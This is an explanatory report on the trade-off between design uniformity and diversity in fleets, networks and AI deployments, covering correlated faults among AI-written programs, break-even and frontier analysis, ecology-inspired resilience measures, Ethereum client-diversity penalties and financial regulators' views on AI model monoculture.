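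These protections slow programs down. In *Too Much PIE Is Bad for Performance*, Payer (2012) measured an average slowdown of about 10 per cent on 32-bit processors for programs that can run at any address. Crane and colleagues measured 6.4 per cent for Readactor. Both take far fewer resources than a second program, but they protect against much less. Ten hospital generators with different memory layouts would all still lock on 29 February, because the bug is in the program's logic. A thief with a stolen password can still log in to every copy. And because a wrong guess about the memory layout crashes the program, an attacker who only wants to stop a fleet may not need to guess correctly.

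### Inside one vehicle or across the fleet?

A designer also has to decide where to put the variety. *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems* (Madahar and Ashmore, 2019) distinguishes variety within a single vehicle from variety across a fleet, and the two can have opposite effects.

Suppose a port can keep its ships moving with half of its vehicles, and has two programs for detecting obstacles. It can install both in every vehicle and have the vehicle stop if either program detects something, or it can install one program in half the fleet and the other in the rest. Each program has a 2 per cent chance a year of a fault that makes it miss real obstacles, and a separate 2 per cent chance of a fault that makes it report obstacles that aren't there. The two programs' faults are independent.

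| Yearly chance | Both programs in every vehicle | Half the fleet with each program |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet misses obstacles | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Half the fleet misses obstacles | None | 3.92% |
| Whole fleet stops for no reason | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Half the fleet stops for no reason | None | 3.92% |

Running two different programs in each vehicle protects the people near it, because one program detects what the other misses. But this also makes a shutdown of the port about 100 times as likely, because a false alarm in either program stops every vehicle. Giving each vehicle a single program, and varying the program across the fleet, keeps the port open but doesn't protect a worker in front of a vehicle whose program has failed.

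The port could combine the two arrangements by installing programs A and B in half its vehicles and C and D in the rest. The chance that half the fleet misses obstacles would then fall to about 0.08 per cent, and the chance that false alarms stop the whole fleet would be about 0.16 per cent. The port would have to pay for four programs, and each vehicle would need enough computing power to run two.

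According to safety guidance from the University of York, a lack of variety between primary and backup systems was a key factor in the 2003 North American blackout, when both failed in the same way.

### Does machine learning make variety cheaper?

Madahar and Ashmore argue that variety could be cheaper and more useful in autonomous systems than in traditional software. Traditional software is expensive to write twice, but a developer can produce another machine-learning model by training again with different data or a different method. Because nobody can specify exactly how a vehicle should behave in every situation, different implementations may also perform better together than one alone.

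They are probably right about the cost of producing versions, now that AI systems can write even conventional programs cheaply. When Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with such systems, 48 programs passed the entry test and 21 did not. Twelve of the 21 failed because the AI system never delivered the required program, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong answer. A buyer can afford many such failures when each attempt is cheap.

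The 48 programs gave much less protection than they would have if their failures had been independent. At least two failed together on 429 of the million inputs, rather than the expected 115 or so. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the AI coding tool, such as from Claude Code to Gemini, helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs, 55 per cent of those from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 per cent of those from the same tool.

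Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's fifteen conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but that isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 10, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust programs because it was in the method, not the language.

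The mistake also explains why voting by three programs tended to work either perfectly or hardly at all. The groups with any failures averaged about 416 each, and none had more than 419. In those groups, at least two programs usually shared the mistake, so the wrong answer won the vote.

A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has about an 8 per cent chance of appearing in 200 random tests, which is why so many faulty programs passed the entry test. A few deliberate tests with long, flat triangles would have exposed it. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program from each combination of tool, model and language, so other tasks may produce more varied mistakes.

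Trained models from different developers also share many errors, and even when training is cheap, each version must still be certified and maintained. Mixed teams of language models have beaten teams of copies of the best model only in some cases, which only partly supports Madahar and Ashmore's expectation that variety will improve performance.

Ashmore (2025), in *AI, Diversity and Optimisation*, describes AI as a threat to variety and argues that developers should reduce diversity only as a clear choice, when the benefits significantly outweigh the disadvantages. The paper also recommends automated methods for preserving diversity throughout development and in how people use large language models. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that such methods should measure which inputs make each version fail, because counting tools, models and languages would have greatly overstated the variety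 among their 48 programs.

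## How should a designer set the cost of variety against the danger of uniformity?

Following Ashmore's advice requires some way to compare the benefits of reducing diversity with the disadvantages. The benefits of uniformity arrive every day and are easy to count, while its main disadvantage may not appear for decades. A designer can express both in money by working through six steps:

1. Define a collapse, including how many components must keep working and for how long the system can manage with fewer.
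2. List the faults that could disable many components at once, and note which designs each fault would reach.
3. Estimate how often each class fails, and how often one cause disables several classes together.
4. Price each candidate mix, counting both lost performance and the extra cost of keeping several classes.
5. Compare that price with the reduction in expected losses from collapse.
6. Change the uncertain numbers one at a time and see which of them reverse the choice.

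For the city with 300 delivery vehicles, a collapse means having fewer than 180 running. The definition also needs a duration, because if the pharmacies keep two days' stock, an outage of one afternoon is just a nuisance.

In the second step, the designer has to count classes separately for each fault. If A and B use motors from the same factory, a bad batch could stop 200 of the 300 vehicles, which is more than the city can lose.

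### The break-even cost of a collapse

Suppose design A completes 98 per cent of its trips, B 96 per cent and C 95 per cent. A fleet with 100 of each completes 96.33 per cent on average, which is 1.67 percentage points less than a fleet of A alone. If each percentage point is worth $100,000 a year, variety costs about $167,000 a year, before fixed costs such as approvals and training.

Variety is worth that price if

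cost of a collapse > yearly cost of variety / (chance of collapse with one class − chance with several)

If each design has a yearly fault rate of 2 per cent, the chance of collapse is 2 per cent for the uniform fleet and about 0.12 per cent for the equal mix. The table shows the division for this case and for two others in which a cause shared by all three designs accounts for part of each one's fault chance.

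| Part of the fault chance that is common | Chance of collapse with three designs | Division | Break-even cost of a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118% | $166,667 / (0.02 − 0.00118) | $8.9 million |
| One tenth | 0.296% | $166,667 / (0.02 − 0.00296) | $9.8 million |
| One half | 1.030% | $166,667 / (0.02 − 0.01030) | $17.2 million |

A small chance of a fault shared by all the designs more than doubles the mixed fleet's chance of collapse, but it hardly changes the decision because the mixed fleet still avoids most of the collapses that a uniform fleet would suffer. When shared causes account for half the chance of a fault, variety prevents only about half of those collapses, so each collapse has to be nearly twice as costly to justify the same expense.

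The same figures can be used to estimate the value of removing a common cause. If a collapse costs $10 million and a shared mapping service accounts for a tenth of the chance of a fault, giving each design an independent service lowers the expected loss by about $20,000 a year. If the service accounts for half, the saving is about $100,000 a year.

A break-even cost of $8.9 million is high compared with the value of the trips. At $100,000 a point, the uniform fleet's deliveries are worth $9.8 million a year, or about $188,000 a week. To reach that break-even figure, a week-long collapse would have to do about 47 times as much harm as the lost trips alone. Harm on that scale is plausible if patients go without medicine or the city cancels the contract, but not if customers just walk to the shops for a week.

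### Which numbers reverse the choice?

The break-even cost is more sensitive to some estimates than to others. Each row below changes one assumption, with no common cause.

| Changed assumption | Break-even cost of a collapse |
|---|---|
| Every design has a 1% fault rate | $17.2 million |
| Every design has a 4% fault rate | $4.7 million |
| A has a 2% fault rate, B and C 4% | $9.9 million |
| B and C together add $500,000 a year in fixed costs | $35.4 million |
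| The city needs 201 vehicles | None: the mix is worse at any price |

Doubling the fault rates of the two weaker designs matters little, because a collapse still requires two faults. Fixed costs matter much more, but the threshold is the only number in the table that can make variety useless. If the city needs 201 vehicles instead of 180, losing any one class of 100 causes a collapse, and the mixed fleet collapses in 5.9 per cent of years. A designer with limited time should therefore check the threshold before refining the fault rates.

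The threshold also affects the choice between two mixes that look equally safe. A fleet with 120 vehicles of A, 120 of B and 60 of C loses 1.4 points, or $140,000 a year. But a fault in A or B leaves it with exactly 180 vehicles, and if the true requirement is 181, the city's deliveries stop. The equal mix costs $27,000 more a year and has 20 vehicles to spare after any one fault.

### What an average leaves out

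In an expected-loss calculation, a 2 per cent chance of losing $8 million equals a certain loss of $160,000. This is reasonable for an operator that can pay for a collapse and carry on, but not for one that would go bankrupt and so couldn't earn the money back in later years. Over 20 years, the uniform fleet has a 33 per cent chance of at least one collapse, compared with about 2 per cent for the equal mix. An operator that cannot survive a collapse may sensibly choose the mix even when its average cost is higher. The same applies to losses that money can't repair, such as deaths.

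Calculating averages also requires fault rates, which the designer may not know. If a design has run for ten years without a fault that stopped the whole class, the yearly rate of such faults could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 2 per cent would take about 149 fault-free years. Records of similar designs can help, but only if the new design fails in similar ways.

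Attackers cause a further difficulty because they gain most by studying the most common design, whereas wide use does not make an accidental fault more likely. A fault rate from when a design was rare may therefore be too low once it is widespread. If an attacker can break any one design, keeping every class within the 120 vehicles that the city can lose matters more than any estimate of fault rates.

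An attacker who finds flaws in two designs can exploit both on the same day. When planning for attacks, the designer should therefore assume that faults in the same year overlap, although short accidental faults rarely would.

### Tail losses, regret and the frontier

A designer facing ruinous losses can give extra weight to the worst years, a method known as tail-weighted loss. A common version averages the losses over the worst 1 or 5 per cent of years. If a collapse costs $5 million, which is below the break-even figure, expected loss favours the uniform fleet.

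| Years included in the average | All design A | Equal mix of three |
|---|---|---|
| All years | $0.10 million | $0.17 million |
| Worst 5% | $2.00 million | $0.29 million |
| Worst 1% | $5.00 million | $0.76 million |
| Worst 0.1% | $5.00 million | $5.17 million |

The mixed fleet does far better than the uniform one over the worst 5 or 1 per cent of years. Over the worst 0.1 per cent it does slightly worse, because both fleets collapse in all of those years and the mixed fleet has the added cost of variety. The main objection to the method is that the answer depends on the cut-off, which the problem does not determine. The designer also has the least data about the rarest years.

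Minimax regret lets a designer choose without assigning probabilities to unknown fault rates. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice for the conditions that actually occur, and the designer picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a collapse costs $10 million, and the fault rate of every design may be either 0.2 or 4 per cent.

| Fleet | Expected yearly loss at 0.2% | Expected yearly loss at 4% | Largest regret |
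|---|---|---|---|
| All design A | $20,000 | $400,000 | $187,000 |
| Equal mix of three | $167,000 | $213,000 | $147,000 |

The rule selects the mix. But if the designer lowers the higher rate from 4 to 3 per cent, the uniform fleet's largest regret falls to $107,000 and the rule selects the uniform fleet instead. This sensitivity is the main objection to minimax regret. An extreme case can determine the choice however unlikely it is, so whoever lists the cases largely determines the answer.

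A third method lets the designer compare mixes before estimating how much harm a collapse would do. The designer plots each mix by its everyday performance and its chance of collapse, then discards any mix that another beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The remaining mixes form the performance-resilience frontier. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) reports that Davendralingam and DeLaurentis drew a similar frontier for an invented naval force, showing the best performance available at each level of development risk.

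The next table compares six fleets for the city, assuming that designs D and E each complete 94 per cent of trips, each extra design has fixed costs of $250,000 a year, and each spare vehicle costs $10,000 a year.

| Fleet | Yearly cost of variety without fixed costs | With fixed costs | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 A | $0 | $0 | 2% |
| 150 A, 150 B | $100,000 | $350,000 | 3.96% |
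| 120 A, 120 B, 60 C | $140,000 | $640,000 | 0.12% |
| 100 each of A, B and C | $167,000 | $667,000 | 0.12% |
| 60 each of A, B, C, D and E | $260,000 | $1,260,000 | 0.008% |
| 180 A, 180 B (60 of B as spares) | $680,000 | $930,000 | 0.04% |

The fleet with 150 of each of two designs can be ruled out because it costs more than the uniform fleet and collapses more often. Without fixed costs, a fleet of five designs is both cheaper and safer than a fleet of two designs with spares. When each design adds fixed costs for approvals and training, the two-design fleet with spares becomes the cheaper of the two and joins the frontier.

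The main objection to a frontier is that somebody still has to decide how much a collapse matters. They should also compare each fleet with the next cheaper one on the frontier, not only with the uniform fleet. Without fixed costs, moving from classes of 120, 120 and 60 vehicles to five equal classes costs $120,000 a year and lowers the chance of collapse by only 0.11 percentage points. That step is worthwhile only if a collapse costs more than about $108 million, but comparing five designs directly with one would make five seem worthwhile from about $13 million. The frontier also omits anything not on its two axes, such as the equal mix's margin of 20 vehicles.

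### Do ecosystems show the right balance?

To draw a frontier for a large system, a designer has to simulate many layouts under many faults. Some engineers have looked to ecology for a quicker method. Food webs have survived droughts, fires and floods, and ecologists can measure how much each one relies on a few efficient energy routes rather than many overlapping ones. If resilient engineered systems fall in the same range as food webs on this measure, a designer could use it to pick out promising layouts without simulating any faults.

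The measure is the degree of system order. Let p_ij be the fraction of all the flow in a network that goes from component i to component j, r_i the fraction that leaves i, and c_j the fraction that arrives at j. Then

degree of order = Σ p_ij log2(p_ij / (r_i c_j)) / (−Σ p_ij log2 p_ij)

The numerator measures how well the source of a flow predicts its destination, and the denominator is the highest value the numerator could reach. The ratio is 1 if every flow has a single fixed route and 0 if knowing the source doesn't help predict the destination.

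If two radars send equal amounts of data, each to its own command post, the degree of order is 1. If each radar splits its data equally between the two posts, the degree of order is 0. If each sends nine-tenths to its own post and a tenth to the other, it is 0.36. Ecologists also use a "robustness" score, which multiplies the degree of order by its negative logarithm. The score is highest when the degree of order is about 0.37, so by that standard the third arrangement is almost ideal.

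Chatterjee, Layton and Malak (2019), in *Ecology-Inspired Technique for Resilient Engineered System of Systems Design*, tested the idea on twenty layouts for an invented surveillance network. They removed one, two or three systems, calculated how much performance the remaining systems could recover in the worst credible case, and divided that by the operating cost. This ratio rose as the routes became more redundant, peaked and then fell. The best layouts were closer to the efficient end of the scale when one system failed, and closer to the redundant end when two or three failed. The best intermediate level therefore depended on how severe a loss the designer expected, although the shortcut was meant to work without that information.

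In a larger study, *Ecology-Inspired Techniques for Resilient Design of System of Systems (SoS)*, Malak, Layton and colleagues (2021) generated many layouts automatically. For each one, they removed every possible combination of a given number of components or links and added up the performance lost until recovery. They then drew the frontier between resilience and development cost. More than about 85 per cent of the layouts on it fell within the range found in ecosystems when components failed, and more than about 75 per cent when links failed. Most of the exceptions were either very cheap or very resilient.

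Those percentages would mean little if most of the layouts off the frontier were also in the ecological range. Malak and colleagues therefore tested whether layouts in the range performed better, scoring every layout on a weighted sum of lost resilience and development cost. Layouts in the range did better on average when resilience had half or three-quarters of the weight, but there was no significant difference when cost had three-quarters. The range is therefore useful to designers who already care a good deal about resilience, but they can't use it to decide how much to care.

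Watson (2022), in *Biologically Inspired Heuristics and Tactics to Improve System of Systems Resilience*, gives more reasons for doubt. Watson scored resilience by breaking each link in a network and comparing how well the components then performed with how they would have done otherwise. A score of 1 means no loss. The results vary a great deal between test systems:

| Test systems | Result |
|---|---|
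| 31 invented food webs, each with 15 species | The most resilient (0.971) had the lowest ecological robustness, while the one with the highest robustness scored only 0.919 |
| 40 real ecosystems | Of 20 network measures, only one, which concerns loops in the network, correlated at least moderately with resilience across the whole set |
| 16 variants of a Swiss forestry industry | Resilience rose with ecological robustness (correlation 0.64) |
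| 100 random networks | Lowering the degree of order gave no significant gain in resilience |

The food web and forestry results conflict less than they seem to. Every forestry variant had a degree of order above 0.41, on the efficient side of the peak, so variants with more redundancy also scored higher on robustness. The food webs covered only a narrow range near the peak, and Watson warns against generalising from them. But a standard that works only when the designer knows a network is too efficient gives less guidance than a best level would.

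Watson also turned the correlations into 13 design rules, nine of which significantly improved the random networks. The largest average gain, 0.06, came from shortening the average path through the network. Applying eight rules together to a model of the North American copper industry raised its score from 0.740 to 0.881, and a similar redesign of Austria's plastic flows raised their score from 0.895 to 0.922. Both redesigns were hypothetical, and because each followed many rules at once, they don't show which rules helped.

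Ecosystems may also not be a valid standard for engineering, even in principle. Watson argues that surviving ecosystems are more resilient than those that died out, but they needed only enough resilience to persist, and Watson suggests that they may not have the maximum. A forest can also persist while losing species and taking decades to regrow, but comparable losses and delays would count as failure in an ambulance service. Malak and colleagues point out that ecologists mostly track energy, which is conserved. Engineered systems have several kinds of flow, including data, which a radar can send to ten places without having any less of it. *Extending Ecological Network Analysis to Design Resilient Cyber-Physical System of Systems* (Chatterjee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the analysis to systems that combine physical and digital links.

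The measure has a more basic limitation for choosing between uniformity and variety, because it counts routes and not designs. Malak and colleagues stress that redundant pathways are not the same as redundant components or functions. Ten identical radars and ten different ones get the same score if they send the same data to the same places. The measure is useful for reducing thousands of layouts to a few, as Malak and colleagues propose, before simulating particular disruptions in detail. A designer would still have to list the shared faults and divide the components into classes.

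### Training one coordinator for several conditions

Before adding another class of component, a designer can ask whether the existing design could handle a wider range of conditions. Çetinkaya and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a simulated firefighting fleet of five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. A single AI coordinator assigned each aircraft a tactic every ten minutes, and the aircraft chose their own targets. The coordinator learned by trial and error over 150,000 simulated fires.

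The researchers trained one coordinator on fires in Palisades, California, one on harder fires in a town in the Pyrenees, and one on both at once with the same total number of fires. They then tested each coordinator on 1,000 fires in each place and 1,000 on the Greek island of Salamis, where none had trained. A score near 1 means little damage, and a negative score means the fire escaped.

| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
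|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule, no training | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |

The coordinator trained only on Palisades did worse than a simple fixed rule in both of the other places. In the Pyrenees its regret, the gap between its score and the best one, was 0.132. Training on both places removed that weakness with no measurable loss in the conditions each specialist had trained for. In Palisades the broader coordinator was 0.001 better than the specialist, with a margin of error of about 0.011 either way, so a small loss remains possible.

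Depending on the schedule, training on fires from both places could reduce performance in each. A coordinator trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires scored 0.941 in Palisades and −0.006 in the Pyrenees, worse than the specialist in each place. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that it partly forgot the first set while learning the second. Broader training also gave only partial protection against harsher weather. In hotter, drier and windier conditions, the score of the other coordinator trained on both sets fell from 0.973 to 0.380 in Palisades, though it still scored highest of those tested.

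The comparison between these particular coordinators is fairly reliable because it used a large number of test fires. It is weaker evidence about the training methods, because the main comparison used only one coordinator of each kind, and another training run might turn out differently. The simulation also gave the coordinator perfect information and aircraft that always followed its orders, and it did not test the loss of aircraft or airports.

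The broader training made one design more robust to changing conditions, but it did not add a second class. All ten aircraft still took their tactics from the same coordinator, so a bug in it could misdirect the whole fleet.

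## How can separate owners be brought to accept a second-best component?

A designer can act on a break-even figure only if someone can choose the mix for the whole system. When the components have separate owners, an owner who picks a less common one bears all of its drawbacks but shares the protection with everyone else.

Suppose two companies each own 50 of a port's 100 vehicles, and the port needs at least 50 working vehicles to stay open. In normal conditions, a company earns $1 million a year with design A and $700,000 with design B. Each year, each design has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that stops every vehicle of that design. Faults in the two designs are independent, but if both occur in the same year, they overlap. If the port closes, each company loses $10 million. The table shows average yearly profits after these losses.

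| | Second company uses A | Second company uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First company uses A | $800,000 each | First $996,000, second $696,000 |
| First company uses B | First $696,000, second $996,000 | $500,000 each |

If both companies use A, the port closes in 2 per cent of years, which costs each an average of $200,000 a year, compared with 0.04 per cent and $4,000 if they use different designs. Yet each company earns more with A whatever the other does. A company that switches to B gives up $300,000 and saves itself $196,000 in closure costs, while its rival saves the same amount without giving up anything.

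Both companies therefore use A and together earn $1.6 million, when they could earn $1.692 million with one design each. The company that keeps A can solve this by paying the other $150,000 a year to switch, so that each earns $846,000.

This bargain is much harder to strike among many owners. If 100 companies owned one vehicle each, 50 of them would have to switch before the port could survive a fault in A, so a company that switched alone would accept a worse component without gaining any protection. Owners may also not know how exposed they are. In *Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), elmerdata points out that a buyer of an AI model can't tell how closely its judgements match those of other models in the system, because that depends on what everyone else bought.

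### Charging owners for failing together

A fine for joint failure lowers the profits in the two cells where both companies use the same design. In the port, a fine of more than about $5.3 million on each company for every closure would make B the better choice for a company whose rival uses A. Each company would still prefer the other to switch.

Ethereum has two penalties that work this way. The first, slashing, applies to a validator that contradicts itself, for example by casting two different votes for the same stretch of the ledger. The network starts to remove the validator and immediately takes 1/4096 of its deposit, according to Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*. That is about 0.008 ETH from a deposit of 32 ETH. Eighteen days later it takes a second amount, for which eth2book's *Slashing* gives the formula

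correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB / T)

B is the validator's deposit, T is the total of all active deposits, and S is the total deposits of validators slashed within 18 days before or after this validator's slashing.

| Share of all deposits slashed in the period | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0096 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One-third or more | 32 ETH |

An owner whose client has such a bug therefore loses little if few others run that client, but loses everything if a third of the network runs it.

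The second penalty is the inactivity leak on absent validators. eth2book's *Inactivity leak* shows that a validator with balance B that stays offline for t epochs of a leak loses about t(t + 1)B / 2^25, as long as B stays roughly constant. With 32 ETH, that is about 0.05 ETH after one day (225 epochs) and 0.44 ETH after three days, nine times as much. A validator that never returns loses almost half its deposit over nearly three weeks before the network ejects it. Validators that stay online lose no deposit, though they earn nothing for voting during the leak.

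According to eth2book's *Diversity*, both rules are designed to encourage variety. A client used by less than a third of the network can't cause a leak by going offline, so its users avoid that penalty unless other clients fail too.

The leak gives an owner who considers only average losses little reason to choose a less common client. Suppose the largest client has a 2 per cent chance a year of a fault that stops finality for a day. The leak would then cost each of its users 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001 ETH a year on average. A validator with 32 ETH earns roughly 1 ETH a year, so an owner would be worse off with a less common client that missed just 0.2 per cent more of those rewards. The first leak on the main network, in May 2023, was also a weak deterrent. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* puts the loss at about $0.27 per validator.

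Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (2024) that penalties which apply only in very rare situations may not be enough to change behaviour. He compared validators in the same publicly known group, such as a company or a staking pool, with artificial groups that had similar failure rates. Brief lapses coincided about 1.8 times as often in the real groups. He therefore proposed penalising ordinary missed votes more heavily when many validators miss them together.

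A formal version of that idea comes from dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*. Under the current rules, a validator that fails alone pays the same as one that fails with 30 per cent of the network. The proposal would multiply one part of an absent validator's penalty by

1 + 765 × (share of deposits offline − recent average share)

up to a maximum of 256. A joint failure of 1 per cent of deposits would raise that part about ninefold, and one of 10 per cent would raise it about 78-fold. dapplion and colleagues applied the formula to the Prysm fault of December 2025. An owner with a tenth of all deposits, offline for the full four and a half hours, would have lost about 2,400 ETH instead of a few. Their earlier version would have raised penalties in that incident by only 1 per cent.

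Small owners tend to take longer to make repairs, so most of the charge falls in the first hours of an outage. In the December 2025 data, validators that took 24 to 36 hours to recover paid 4.7 times as much under the current rules as those that took six to eight hours. With this charge, that ratio would have been 1.5.

The proposal is still a draft. In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) recommended leaving it out of the next upgrade, Hegotá, to limit changes to the voting system. Six graders gave it an average score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. The recommendation is the opinion of the Foundation's protocol teams, not a final decision.

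### Did penalties change which clients owners run?

The leak and the correlation formula were both in force throughout 2025, while Lighthouse grew from about a quarter of the slots that Data Always measured to well over a third, so owners were moving into the range where the leak could hurt them. If we include validators that combine several clients, Lighthouse was involved in up to 51 per cent of slots in January and 69 per cent in December, while Prysm's figure fell from 50 to 38 per cent.

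The December fault seems to have driven some owners away from Prysm. TodayOnChain reports that Prysm's share fell from 22.71 to 18 per cent, with Lighthouse at 52.55 per cent of nodes. These figures come from a different measure, and some of the missing Prysm machines may have been offline. An owner who leaves a client because it failed wants reliability and may therefore choose the most popular alternative. Data Always saw neither a meaningful rise in Lighthouse's use over the following two weeks nor any sign of a move away from it.

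Owners have moved away from a dominant client before. Prysm had about 68 per cent of validators in January 2022, according to eth2book, and roughly a third by May 2023. In January 2024, amid public alarm about the share held by Geth, then the dominant execution client, the exchange Coinbase said it would start using several clients. It explained that Geth had been the only one to meet its technical requirements since 2020 but that "the tide is turning", Cointelegraph (2024) reported. *Client diversity* has since put Geth at 41 per cent and its rival Nethermind at 38.

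The penalties for shared failure were already in place when Coinbase changed its plans, so better alternatives and public pressure are more likely to explain the change. Concentration might have been worse without the penalties, but there is no comparable network without them to test this. The evidence from 2025 shows only that the penalties were too weak to keep the largest client below a third.

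### What financial authorities have said and done

Banks and insurers face a similar choice when they buy AI models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, set out its concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). A flaw in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk. Traders with similar models could all sell at once, and an outage at one AI supplier could stop payments at many firms.

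The committee also explained that good management at each firm may not prevent this, because firms may lack the information or incentive to consider how their choices affect the system. It did not treat greater uniformity as inevitable, since open-source models could reduce dependence on a few suppliers and AI that tailors investments to each customer could make portfolios less alike.

Other authorities have given similar warnings. In December 2025 an advisory report from the European Systemic Risk Board, ESRB (2025), listed dependence on a few AI providers and the use of similar models among the features that could worsen financial crises. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, called for supervisors to see more clearly how firms use AI, so that they can detect shared exposures and herding. BIS's *Progress and peril* also recommends that cyber-resilience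 rules account for the system's reliance on a few technology providers.

None of these documents requires a firm to use a less common model. Britain's existing binding rules instead cover how each firm manages its own models and data. A 2023 law also created a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators published its rules in November 2024. The committee said some AI suppliers could come under the regime in future.

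Making a shared supplier safer through supervision can work better than making firms use different designs. If supervision halved design A's fault rate in the port example, two companies using A would earn $900,000 each. Their combined $1.8 million would be more than they could earn by using different designs, so the case for variety would disappear. But supervision can't help against a fault that neither the supplier nor the supervisor finds.

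For now the Bank of England is mainly gathering information. The committee's plans include regular surveys of firms and figures on AI suppliers' market shares, and further measures are possible if the risks grow. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank is also running tests to understand the risks and opportunities, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

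### Buying from two suppliers

An owner can also divide its purchases. If each port company bought 25 vehicles of A and 25 of B, both would earn $846,000, the same as with the side payment. Neither would then gain by returning to A alone, because a fault in A would stop 75 vehicles and close the port. However, a company wouldn't gain by dividing its purchases first, since its 25 vehicles of B can't keep the port open while the other company runs only A. A rule or contract that makes both companies start together could therefore be enough.

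This works only if the suppliers are really separate. Suppose a bank buys fraud checks from two vendors and needs only one of them to be working. Each vendor has a 1 per cent chance of an outage on a given day, and both rent an AI model from a third company that also has a 1 per cent chance of an outage.

| Arrangement | Chance that the bank has no fraud checks |
|---|---|
| One vendor | 1.99% |
| Two vendors, same AI company | 1.01% |
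| Two vendors, separate AI companies | 0.04% |

The second vendor roughly halves the risk, but using separate AI companies would have cut it about fiftyfold. Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and elmerdata notes that two separate purchases can provide only one opinion.

### Limiting one supplier's share

A cap removes some cells from the payoff table. If the port allowed no more than 50 vehicles of any one design, the two companies could not both rely on A. They would still have to decide which uses B, since the right to use A is worth $300,000 a year. The port could auction that right and give the money to the company that uses B. A price of $150,000 would leave both with $846,000.

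Germany's staggered cut-offs for solar inverters in effect capped the share of inverters with the same setting, and each inverter keeps its setting. Capping a supplier's share of customers is harder because that share can change even when the supplier does nothing. If a supplier has 30 of 100 customers and a rival with 20 closes, the supplier's share rises to 37.5 per cent, assuming the rival's customers join the remaining suppliers in proportion to their size. If that exceeds the cap, a regulator has to tell some customers to leave a product that works.

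A cap on each component's share can also fail to protect against a fault that several components have in common. On the Holesky test network, three separately written clients had the same wrong setting, so limiting each client to a third would not have prevented the failure. A cap on clients would be hard to enforce on Ethereum's main network, because validators don't have to declare which client they run.

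### Disclosing what owners have in common

Disclosure doesn't change the payoffs, but it shows owners which cell of the payoff table they are in. It could help most where owners can't see the shared component. elmerdata describes a study by Bommasani and colleagues of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same assessment vendor. Forty-two of the vendor's models screened applicants for more than one company. An applicant had to submit 25 applications to bring the chance that all would be rejected below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers could measure this because they had the vendor's data, which hardly any vendor provides.

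The disclosures that regulators require may not cover how many owners use the same component. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of an independent bias audit. The audit compares how a tool treats different groups of people, but doesn't cover how many employers use it.

Telling owners that they share a dependency doesn't compensate them for leaving it. People have publicly discussed Ethereum's client shares for years, but Lighthouse's share still rose above one-third. Publishing shares may even attract buyers to the leader if they take popularity as a sign of quality. The information also has to stay available. Blockprint, an earlier source of data on Ethereum's clients, closed during 2025, which is one reason Data Always turned to relay records.

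### Can regulators make the problem worse?

A regulator that demands variety everywhere will sometimes do harm. If attackers need to breach only one system, as with the hospitals' shared patient records, a second design gives them another way in. Penalties for joint failure can also discourage useful differences. According to one reply to Buterin's proposal, validators in Latin America and Africa already miss votes regularly. Treating those misses as a correlated failure would give owners a reason to leave those regions, making the network less geographically varied. According to another reply, large owners could afford to build several different setups and appear decentralised without giving up any control.

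Regulators can also create uniformity by certifying only a few designs. Heinrich and colleagues argued that European insurance rules had helped make risk models uniform in this way. Fixed approval costs alone are enough to cause uniformity. If approval costs $2 million, it adds $2,000 per vehicle for a design used in 1,000 vehicles, but $40,000 per vehicle for one used in 50. Few owners would choose the rarer design at that price, even if it performed just as well.

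The best answer is to limit how much a single fault can disable and let owners decide how to meet that limit. A port authority could require that no single fault stop more than half of the vehicles, and the companies could comply with different software, staged updates or a second design, whichever cost least. The authority would first have to check that the port can survive losing half of its vehicles. Otherwise a second design adds risk, because a fault in either design could shut the port. The companies would also have to disclose enough evidence for the authority to identify the faults their vehicles share.

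Approval costs can be reduced more directly by simplifying approval itself. In its advice on supply chains for critical inputs, BIS suggests doing this for alternative suppliers, as well as mapping dependencies. If simpler approval cut the fixed cost to $200,000, the fixed cost per vehicle for the rare design would fall from $40,000 to $4,000. The saving should come from sharing test equipment and avoiding repeated paperwork rather than from weaker tests, which might let through an alternative that fails too often to protect anyone.
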